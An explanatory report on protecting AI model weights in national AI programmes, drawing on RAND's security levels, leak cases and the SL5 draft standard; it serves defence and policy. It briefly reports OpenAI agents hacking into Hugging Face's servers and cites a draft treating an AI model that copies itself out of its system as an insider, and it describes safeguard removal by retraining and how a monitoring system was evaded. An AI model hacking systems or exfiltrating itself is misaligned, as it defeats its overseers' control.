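# Securing AI Model Weights in National AI Programmes: How Fragmented Infrastructure Affects Theft and Leakage

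## What model weights are and how a national programme comes to hold them

Model weights are the numerical parameters that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's involvement. A national AI programme is a state's organised effort to build or obtain advanced AI. Such a programme usually spreads weights, or access to them, across companies, laboratories and supercomputing centres, and sometimes data centres abroad.

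Weights could be stolen or leaked from any place where they are stored or can be accessed. Theft is copying by someone with no right to the weights, and leakage is their escape through error or through someone who had legitimate access. No known study measures whether fragmented programmes lose more than unified ones, though it seems natural to expect that they do. The evidence consists of incidents (most of which involved other kinds of data), expert judgement and argument.

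### Why a copy is enough

A language model performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Software turns text into lists of numbers, and each layer of the model transforms those numbers and passes them on. A basic layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, y the output, W the layer's weights, b a second set of learned numbers (the biases) and f a fixed function. Training repeatedly adjusts W and b to improve the model's outputs. Security specialists usually call both sets "weights". A model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

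After training, these numbers are stored like any other data. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes them as essentially a single computer file. The file's size is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each, so a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND put the leading models of the time in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. RAND thinks the size helps defenders, who can more easily notice or block such a large transfer, but two terabytes still fit on a portable drive.

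A thief who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of developing it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of training data for GPT-4, in addition to the research behind the algorithms. The sums have since risen, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts investment in the most powerful models at billions of dollars.

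According to RAND, the thief still needs two things. One is inference compute, the hardware and electricity to run the finished model. RAND estimated its cost at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The hardware also needs enough memory to hold the model. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip in 2024, has 80 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. Most hobbyists couldn't afford to run a stolen model that large, but a state or a well-funded company could.

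Using the weights also requires the architecture, the plan for how the model's layers fit together. Without it, the file is a set of numbers in no known order. This is a weak barrier to a thief, because many researchers and engineers need the architecture for their daily work, and it is small enough that one of them could memorise it. RAND adds that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

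Most of the developer's safeguards do not come with the weights. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but it does so with separate software. Training can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that closed models are on average more capable than those whose weights developers publish, and that thieves would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures on a legitimate company.

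No one can recall a copy, either. A website can delete the file, which stops casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it and post it elsewhere. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts that the model was eventually withdrawn but continued to circulate.

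Access to a model is a different matter. Bengio and colleagues set out a range of arrangements, from models that outsiders cannot touch at all, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone may download. Someone with access through an interface sends questions to the developer's machines and gets answers back, while the weights stay where they are. In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally published a key of this sort. It opened at least 60 private models, some of them apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data, and it still worked almost two months after the first warning, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). That was a serious lapse, but xAI could end it by cancelling the key. (Heavy querying can also help an outsider train an imitation, which is a separate problem.)

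Openly released weights do not need to be kept secret, because anyone can download them. RAND excludes such models from its analysis for this reason. A ministry that runs a public model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 still has to protect its users' data and prevent tampering with the model. If it trains the model further on confidential material, it creates new, unpublished weights that do need to be kept secret.

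Holding weights also lets an organisation use a model on sensitive data without sending that data elsewhere. When OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked parts of the company's investigation. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company, according to a passage quoted under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Governments with classified data have the same reason to hold weights themselves.

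### From the training cluster to a government's machines

A state can train a model on public supercomputers, download an open one, or receive closed weights from a company under an agreement. It can also buy access to a model, but then it never holds the weights and depends on the company's security. A closed model that a company trains and later gives to a government is the most instructive case, because the most parties handle its weights.

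A model's weights are first produced on a training cluster, where thousands of chips share the work. At intervals the software saves a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. It is accessible to the researchers who run the job, the engineers who maintain the cluster and, if the company rents its machines, some of the cloud operator's staff. An intruder at the cloud operator may also be able to reach it. In October 2026 attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for others. A day later they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own job (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

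Checkpoints and final weights then go into storage, usually with backups. Storage administrators can access them there, as can anyone whose account or automated process has permission to read the files. This group can be much smaller than the group using the model. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, so a laboratory can give its staff an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

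Before release, internal testers, outside contractors and sometimes government institutes evaluate the model. Most of them need only to put questions to it, but tests that retrain the model or examine its inner workings require deeper access. Contractors have already misused such trust in at least one public case: according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their access to get into the protected environment around Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The intruders got to use the model, which falls far short of taking its weights, but a developer would have to place the same kind of trust in a contractor that held a copy.

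Serving a model to customers creates more copies of its weights. The company loads them into the memory of inference servers, perhaps in several data centres, and those servers have to be reachable online around the clock. RAND notes that this limits how far anyone can isolate a commercial model. The staff of each data centre and the developers of the servers' software may also be able to gain access to the weights.

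One partial remedy is confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the machine's operator during processing. But in November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, a widely available program for running models, to execute code on a NEAR AI server, and could have watched users' requests, including those in confidential mode. The company explained that the hardware guards against the operator and the host, whereas the flaw was in software inside the shield. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) mentions only stolen user data. A similar risk to weights can reasonably be inferred, because the program that runs a model must be able to read its weights, so whoever controls that program is well placed to read them too.

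The last step is delivery to a government or partner. The developer might send an encrypted file, deliver disks by hand, or install a machine with the weights already on it. If the recipient keeps the model on an isolated system, with no network connection to less trusted systems, remote theft becomes much harder. But the recipient becomes a second custodian, with its own administrators, suppliers and vetting rules, and the developer may no longer be able to see who accesses the copy.

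### The ways of dividing a programme

A national AI programme needs an AI stack, which includes chips, data centres, networks, software, stored weights, staff and suppliers. An integrated stack has one operator and one security system, whether on one site or a few. A fragmented stack is divided among several sites, operators, security systems or jurisdictions. A programme can be fragmented in one of these respects and unified in another, so the term is not very informative unless the writer specifies which respect is meant.

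The most basic count is the number of full copies. A model split across fifty chips counts as one copy, because one chip's share is of little use alone, but a backup in another city counts as a second. The number of sites determines how many buildings need guards and locks. Operators are counted separately from sites because two operators may share a building, and each hires its own staff and sets its own rules. Suppliers are easy to overlook, since a programme with one site and one copy may still depend on a cloud company, a chip maker, a maintenance contractor and the volunteers who develop free software. Jurisdictions determine whose courts and intelligence services can make demands on the people in charge.

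Shared logins determine whether the other divisions keep an intruder out. Some fragmented programmes have separate parts, so an account at one site does not work at another and no data flows between them. Others are federated, meaning that the parts accept each other's users or exchange jobs and data. Federation makes a shared research network useful, but it also enables lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised system to others that trust it.

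Connecting sites can increase the risk of theft as much as giving more sites a copy of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has five sites and an attacker has a 2% chance per year of breaking into each one, independently of the others. If only one site holds the weights and the sites are separate, the yearly chance of losing them is 2%. If all five hold a copy, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The chance is also 9.6% if only one site holds the weights but the sites are so fully federated that an intruder at any of them can reach that copy.

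Some sites are less secure than others, and a capable attacker will look for the weakest, which makes federation look worse. But a careful federation does not give every user access to every site, and keeping different models at separate sites limits what a thief can take in one break-in. Separation helps much less when every site holds the same model, because a thief needs only one copy.

The Fireworks breaches offer an analogy from ordinary commercial data. Cursor, which makes coding software, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions. Some of those records contained passwords to other Cursor systems, and on 29 October the attacker planted a doctored program in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it, according to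 Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker reached Cursor's systems through Fireworks even though the companies had separate staff and the original key allowed only reading. Nothing in the account suggests that weights were at stake, but an exposed key to a storage area full of weights would let an attacker copy them in the same way.

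### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

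A year on, the statement about theft needs a qualification, again because of Fireworks. In early October 2026, before the attack through its cloud provider, someone used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks later said the breach had "impacted" secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, is more specific and lists a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed. A subheading in the summary describes the weights as leaked, but the text beneath it mentions only unlawful access.

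The intruders in this confirmed break-in reached weights of some kind and may well have copied them. Neither account includes the models' names or any indication that a leading developer's flagship model was among them. The stolen credentials and unfinished models are consistent with the view that weights are most exposed while people are still working on them, but one incident with so few published details is weak evidence for it.

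There is still no public sign of a theft from the leading laboratories. A Financial Times report in early December 2026 contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen weights would have every reason to keep quiet and run them in private, and the victim might never find out. The Financial Times also reported security assessments that put both companies at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, which ProtoThema describes as able to withstand conventional attacks but vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

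## RAND's security levels and the standards built on them

RAND introduced its five security levels in 2024 so that companies and governments could discuss protecting weights in the same terms. Its team interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, six were government information security specialists and six came from the security industry. The others were two insider threat specialists and four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies. The team also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, and held workshops where experts could challenge one another's estimates.

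RAND's work is mostly organised expert judgement. The real attacks it drew on mostly targeted data other than model weights, and RAND did not compare fragmented programmes with integrated ones.

### Attackers and their ways in

RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed against one class of attacker and every weaker class.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation, at most | Level meant to stop it |
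|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3 |
| Leading state institutions, standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications | SL4 |
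| Leading state institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful.

The report then lists 38 attack vectors, which are routes to the weights or parts of such routes. They fall into nine categories:

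- running unauthorised code
- misusing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- reaching data or networks that are hard to access, including isolated ones
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, coercing or planting people

RAND found public evidence that attackers had used most of these attack methods. It kept a few others because experts thought them likely to emerge, or because several experts said they had occurred in secret.

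For each vector, the team estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. These three rows from RAND's table bear most closely on a divided programme:

| Attack vector | Amateurs | Opportunists | Crime groups and insiders | States, standard | States, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional, less secure copies of the data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
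| Vendors with access to information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Remote access to isolated networks | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These percentages are much less precise than they look. The experts scored each vector from one to five, each score stands for a band of about 20 percentage points, and the published scores are rounded averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they disagreed far more about states than about criminals. The estimates assume the target is an average technology company with SL1 security, plus whatever specific defence the attack has to overcome. "Success" means getting closer to the weights, so the 80% in the first row is not a state's chance of stealing a model. The estimates also date from 2024.

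RAND's expert estimates suggest that spare copies of model weights are a serious weakness. The experts thought an ordinary state operation would very probably be able to exploit a poorly guarded copy, but would usually fail to get into an isolated network.

### What each level adds

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL1 an organisation encrypts its weights, logs access to them and keeps them mainly with a standard cloud provider. At SL2 it keeps them only on servers, not laptops, and requires hardware security keys for access. The whole development team may still have access, and researchers may copy the weights to other internal servers if the security team blocks or searches for copies that break its rules. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

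SL3 covers insider threats, so it changes how people work. The organisation keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and the public service may each have a copy, but any new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The machines that hold the weights do not run less secure applications or serve other organisations, and no outside service has access to them.

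Even authorised staff at SL3 cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests three alternatives:

- **Reviewed functions.** Staff use approved software to run or train the model without seeing its parameters. The review has to be strict, because a function that returns just one weight on request could return all of them if someone called it often enough.
- **Capped output.** Staff run their own code on a server that can send out very little data. One of RAND's examples is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year.
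- **An isolated system.** Staff work freely with the weights, but in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

The benchmark allows 100 people to use the capped servers and 50 to use the isolated system. Only 20 may copy the weights. These limits matter because small allowances add up across accounts. RAND also suggests giving approved researchers a gigabyte of output a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, so one researcher would need about 42 years to extract it, while someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months.

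RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict because fewer people then need direct access.

At SL4, the organisation stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It keeps the weights in protected setups, each either a single device or a whole data centre. Every outside connection passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Physical limits, such as low-capacity cables, keep the total yearly output of all connections to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%. The organisation also uses confidential computing where it is available. Third parties never get access,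 and no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval.

SL4 still allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. But RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the requirements, though a more specialised service might. This is a problem for any state that plans to rent ordinary commercial capacity for its most sensitive models.

At SL5, training and any research that needs direct access to the weights would take place on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave it by any route, including on paper or disk, and nobody could work on the system alone. Models in everyday use would run inside sealed devices similar to hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that use cryptographic keys without revealing them. These devices could run or fine-tune a model but could not output its weights. RAND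 knew of no such device in existence. It concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

At the higher levels, RAND also calls for independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because capable states are likely to know of several flaws that the defenders don't.

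### The case for few copies

The report's most direct statement on fragmentation is its SL2 advice that organisations gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. A security team cannot log access to a copy it doesn't know about, or limit the output of a server it doesn't control.

RAND points out that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy even when the rest of the system is well defended. Its examples from other fields include a 2017 case in which someone found a USB stick that appeared to contain Heathrow Airport security files.

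Each extra copy also means every site needs stronger defences to keep the overall risk the same. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer of security, and that the layers are independent. With four layers, the chance of reaching the weights at a single site is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If five sites each hold a copy behind four layers and the attacker tries them all, the chance of reaching at least one copy is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)⁵, or about 28%. To bring the risk back to 6% or less, each site would need seven layers.

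Real layers and sites are rarely so independent. A corrupt administrator might defeat several layers at once, so the layers protect the weights less than the calculation implies. Sites may also share a flaw, and extra copies then add less risk than it implies, because an attacker who can enter one site can enter them all.

RAND's advice mainly concerns copies of the weights that nobody manages. RAND does not argue for a single copy or a single building, so a programme with three well-guarded sites under common rules could follow the advice. A single laboratory whose researchers copy the weights freely would not be following it.

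The benchmarks are harder to apply when infrastructure is divided among several operators, because RAND wrote them for an AI company that can impose its own rules wherever its weights are. The report does consider on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model, as when a ministry hosts a company's closed model. At SL5, RAND expects such copies to sit inside the sealed devices, so the host never has to be trusted with the weights. Until those devices exist, either the ministry would have to match the developer's security or the developer would have to accept weaker protection for that copy.

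Keeping few copies reduces reliability. At SL5, RAND would not let staff connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. It would also forbid any means of recovering a lost key, so an organisation that lost the key to its only copy would lose the model. A second copy can reduce that risk, but the programme would have to guard it as strictly as the first.

The argument for keeping few copies of the weights is strong because it doesn't depend on any of RAND's percentages, only on a security team's need to know where the weights are. It is much less clear how much risk each additional well-protected site adds.

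### What centralising weights cannot protect

A rival could also steal the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", its term for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

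A thief who learns such a technique still has to pay to train a model, but may save years of research. The technique is also much harder to protect than a file of weights. It may be in code on a developer's laptop, in a shared document and known to dozens of employees, any of whom can reveal it in a conversation or a conference talk. Limits on data transfer help protect weights because the files are terabytes in size, but they can't stop someone from passing on an idea that takes one sentence to explain.

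Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five security levels for insights, to go with the five for weights. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. The experts they consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting other human risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. At the top two levels, organisations might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding a central store of weights does.

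Some kinds of fragmentation could therefore make a national programme safer. If separate teams each know only part of a method, a spy in one team learns less. But this only works if the teams keep information from one another, and laboratories are usually linked so that researchers can share what they learn. A programme with separate sites and open discussion would gain little protection for its ideas and still have several sites to guard.

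A programme could also choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level four and its insights at level two because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The two can't be fully separated, though, since a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to make it.

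### From benchmarks to standards

In 2024 RAND stressed that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is much closer to a standard. It contains 262 controls, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue SP 800-53, to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that organisations could implement them step by step within six to twelve months.

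A common list like this is useful to a government with several contractors because an auditor can check 262 controls one by one, whereas contractors told only to "reach SL3" may each interpret the phrase differently. A shared list does not put the sites under shared management, however, and a contractor could still meet the controls on paper but apply them badly.

NIST has been developing its own adaptations of the same catalogue for AI systems since at least August 2025, when it published a concept paper for comment. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST also write voluntary standards against tampering with models, with the two highest levels matched to the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. AI companies do not have to follow such proposals. RAND separately studied how to get developers to comply with security standards, and looked for lessons in the nuclear, chemical and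 health care sectors, where compliance regimes enforce such standards.

The most ambitious document is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit, founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff.

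The draft allows an SL5 network to link buildings in different places, including remote offices, but not to connect to outside networks. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Every building, even a small office, must meet the whole standard, including construction rules that the US government uses for rooms holding highly classified intelligence.

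The weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside this network. An enclave holds only the systems that need direct access to the weights, runs only tested and signed code, and must fit within a single facility. A physical limit caps how much data can leave it, so staff have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks.

This could make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, because chips usually exchange large amounts of data throughout a training run, and a courier cannot replace a fast network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which sites exchange training updates once a day on physical media. They leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. A government that has spread its chips over many regions may therefore have to choose between using them together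 and protecting the resulting model at SL5.

The draft is easier to apply than RAND's SL5 benchmark in one respect, because it deals mainly with models that developers use internally. Its main example is a developer whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own and are worth more for that than for serving customers. Such a developer could isolate its best model without losing much of the model's value. A national programme that wants to offer the same model to hundreds of laboratories would find this harder.

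Vetting staff is another difficulty. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and requires at least two people with the highest clearance to be present in the protected areas. But private companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues think the state may need to help. They also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the system as a type of insider, although they leave specific defences against it to later versions of the draft.

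Nobody yet claims to have finished an SL5 facility. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before developers reach that level. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the SL5 Task Force is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers.

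### Can any system keep out a determined state?

Some security experts think SL5 is unattainable. RAND heard from people who believed no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, and from others who thought SL3 was enough against everyone.

Past breaches support the pessimists. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft despite their heavy investment in security. Attackers also got the Stuxnet worm into Iran's nuclear facilities, which were isolated from the internet. Press accounts that RAND cites describe help from a Dutch mole and a route through hacked suppliers.

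RAND accepts much of this. It does not think that standard products and practices can protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. It also defines an SL5 system modestly, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations, so a system could meet the definition and still have its weights stolen.

But imperfect protection can still be very valuable. Most attackers are not leading states, and even leading states can give top priority to only a few operations. To steal weights from a developer at SL4, they would have to use one of those few rather than one of their hundred or more standard operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, makes a similar case for a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo writes that the programme would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and give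 the United States the option of stopping the most capable ones.

Stuxnet is also an imperfect comparison because it was sabotage. The attackers mainly had to get a small program in, whereas someone stealing weights over a network has to get a very large file out past any limits on output.

The objection is most convincing as a warning about claims to have reached SL5. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and the most advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years. A site could therefore go a decade without a known theft and still not meet SL5. RAND recommends hiring skilled teams to attack the system and giving them employee credentials and full knowledge of its design. That is probably the best test available, but no such team will have a billion dollars and the powers of a state.

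## Losses through people with access: LLaMA, Mistral and a Google engineer

People who already had access caused three of the AI industry's best-known losses. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked to the public a week after Meta announced it would share them with approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of Mistral's models. Between 2022 and 2023 a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied thousands of pages of confidential designs to a personal account. The LLaMA and Mistral cases are direct evidence of how weights leak. Ding took no weights, so his case is only an analogy, but court records describe in unusual detail how he got past Google's monitoring.

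### LLaMA's approved researchers

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It asked people to apply for the weights rather than publishing them openly. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Successful applicants received a link and downloaded the files to their own machines. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

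The arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to mock the application process, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. LLaMA was then the most powerful language model that anyone could download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

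The AI researcher Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn (2023), described how he helped to spread LLaMA. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes and would take 18 minutes to download at that speed. Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then took 90 minutes to put a full copy on a commercial storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people got the model that way.

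Meta could do little beyond closing its own link and asking other companies to remove copies. It did not deny the leak, stood by its way of sharing models and began sending takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a project with a script for downloading LLaMA. GitHub applied the complaint to the project and users' copies of it, 403 in total, but could not remove the torrent or the files on people's own disks. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

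A shorter list of recipients would have been the most obvious control. If each of 4,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. With 40 recipients it would be about 4%. To keep it at 4% with 4,000 recipients, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about one in 100,000, and Meta could not have selected for that level of reliability through an application form. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 had the files by 3 March. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked Meta in a letter that June how many researchers it had approved.

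The senators also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through a programming interface or a sandbox, a restricted environment on Meta's machines. Either would have let people use LLaMA without giving them a file they could pass on, but Meta would have had to provide computing power for thousands of users. Some research also requires the weights themselves, and the senators acknowledged that a full release allows kinds of testing that closed systems make harder. A sandbox that let researchers retrain or examine the model would have met many of the researchers' needs, but it would have taken longer to set up than a download page.

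The LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how a company behaves when it badly wants to keep a model secret, because Meta's stated purpose was to spread access. In July 2023 it released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for many commercial uses. A national programme would presumably vet the recipients of a sensitive model much more strictly. But the leak does show how little time a developer has to react, since it was too late to contain the model by the time Meta closed the link.

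### Mistral's early customer

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model with about 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face under the name "miqu". People who tried it suspected that it came from Mistral, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this in a post on X. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an unnamed early-access customer and described the file as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model.

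Mistral's list of recipients was presumably far shorter than Meta's, but each organisation on such a list chooses which of its staff can open the files. A national programme that sent a model to ten laboratories could therefore give perhaps several hundred people access. The programme could require each laboratory to name those people and keep the number low, though it would have to trust the laboratory to report honestly.

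Watermarks are a partial remedy. A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy, for example by adjusting some of the parameters in a set pattern or by training the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. If a copy turns up in public, the developer can use the mark to identify the recipient it came from. Mensch did not say how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it had led the company to the customer. In the LLaMA case, the leaker's download link may have served as a crude mark. Presser thought Meta could find the leaker by checking the link against its records, but this was a guess about how Meta's approval system worked.

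A mark can help trace weights only after they have leaked. It may not survive compression or further training, and it identifies an organisation more easily than a person. It is mainly useful as a deterrent, because employees who know that their employer's copy is traceable have a reason not to post it. That might well have stopped an enthusiast, but it would do much less against a spy, who would run the model in private and never give the developer a copy to examine.

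### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, which gave him access to confidential material about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files of this material to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips (TPUs), the machines built around them, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. They might have helped a competitor build a system for training its own models, but nobody could have used them to run a Google model.

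In June 2022 a young Chinese technology company, Rongshu, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan referred to experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

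Google had many of the usual defences. It restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose work involved them, logged transfers to outside storage, limited network access for staff travelling in China, and had an alarm for employees who seemed to be in two places at once. Ding got around the monitoring of uploads by copying text and screenshots from internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

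Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at the trial that this worked because Google's upload monitor relied partly on contextual details, such as a document's authors and internal folder, and copying the text into a note removed them. The Wire China reported in its coverage of the trial that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. If one event in 10,000 had raised an alarm, investigators would have had 600 to check every day.

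Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded another 66 files from China. Some contained information about employees, and the security team worried that he might be about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier files, which Ding apparently still had. He sent his resignation on 26 December, and the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* states that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier.

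Ding had also asked an intern to scan his badge at the office so that he would appear to be in California. This should have made him easier to catch, because his laptop was connecting from China on days when his badge was used in the United States. Google had built its alarm to detect that kind of mismatch, but according to The Wire China, the company failed to flag it.

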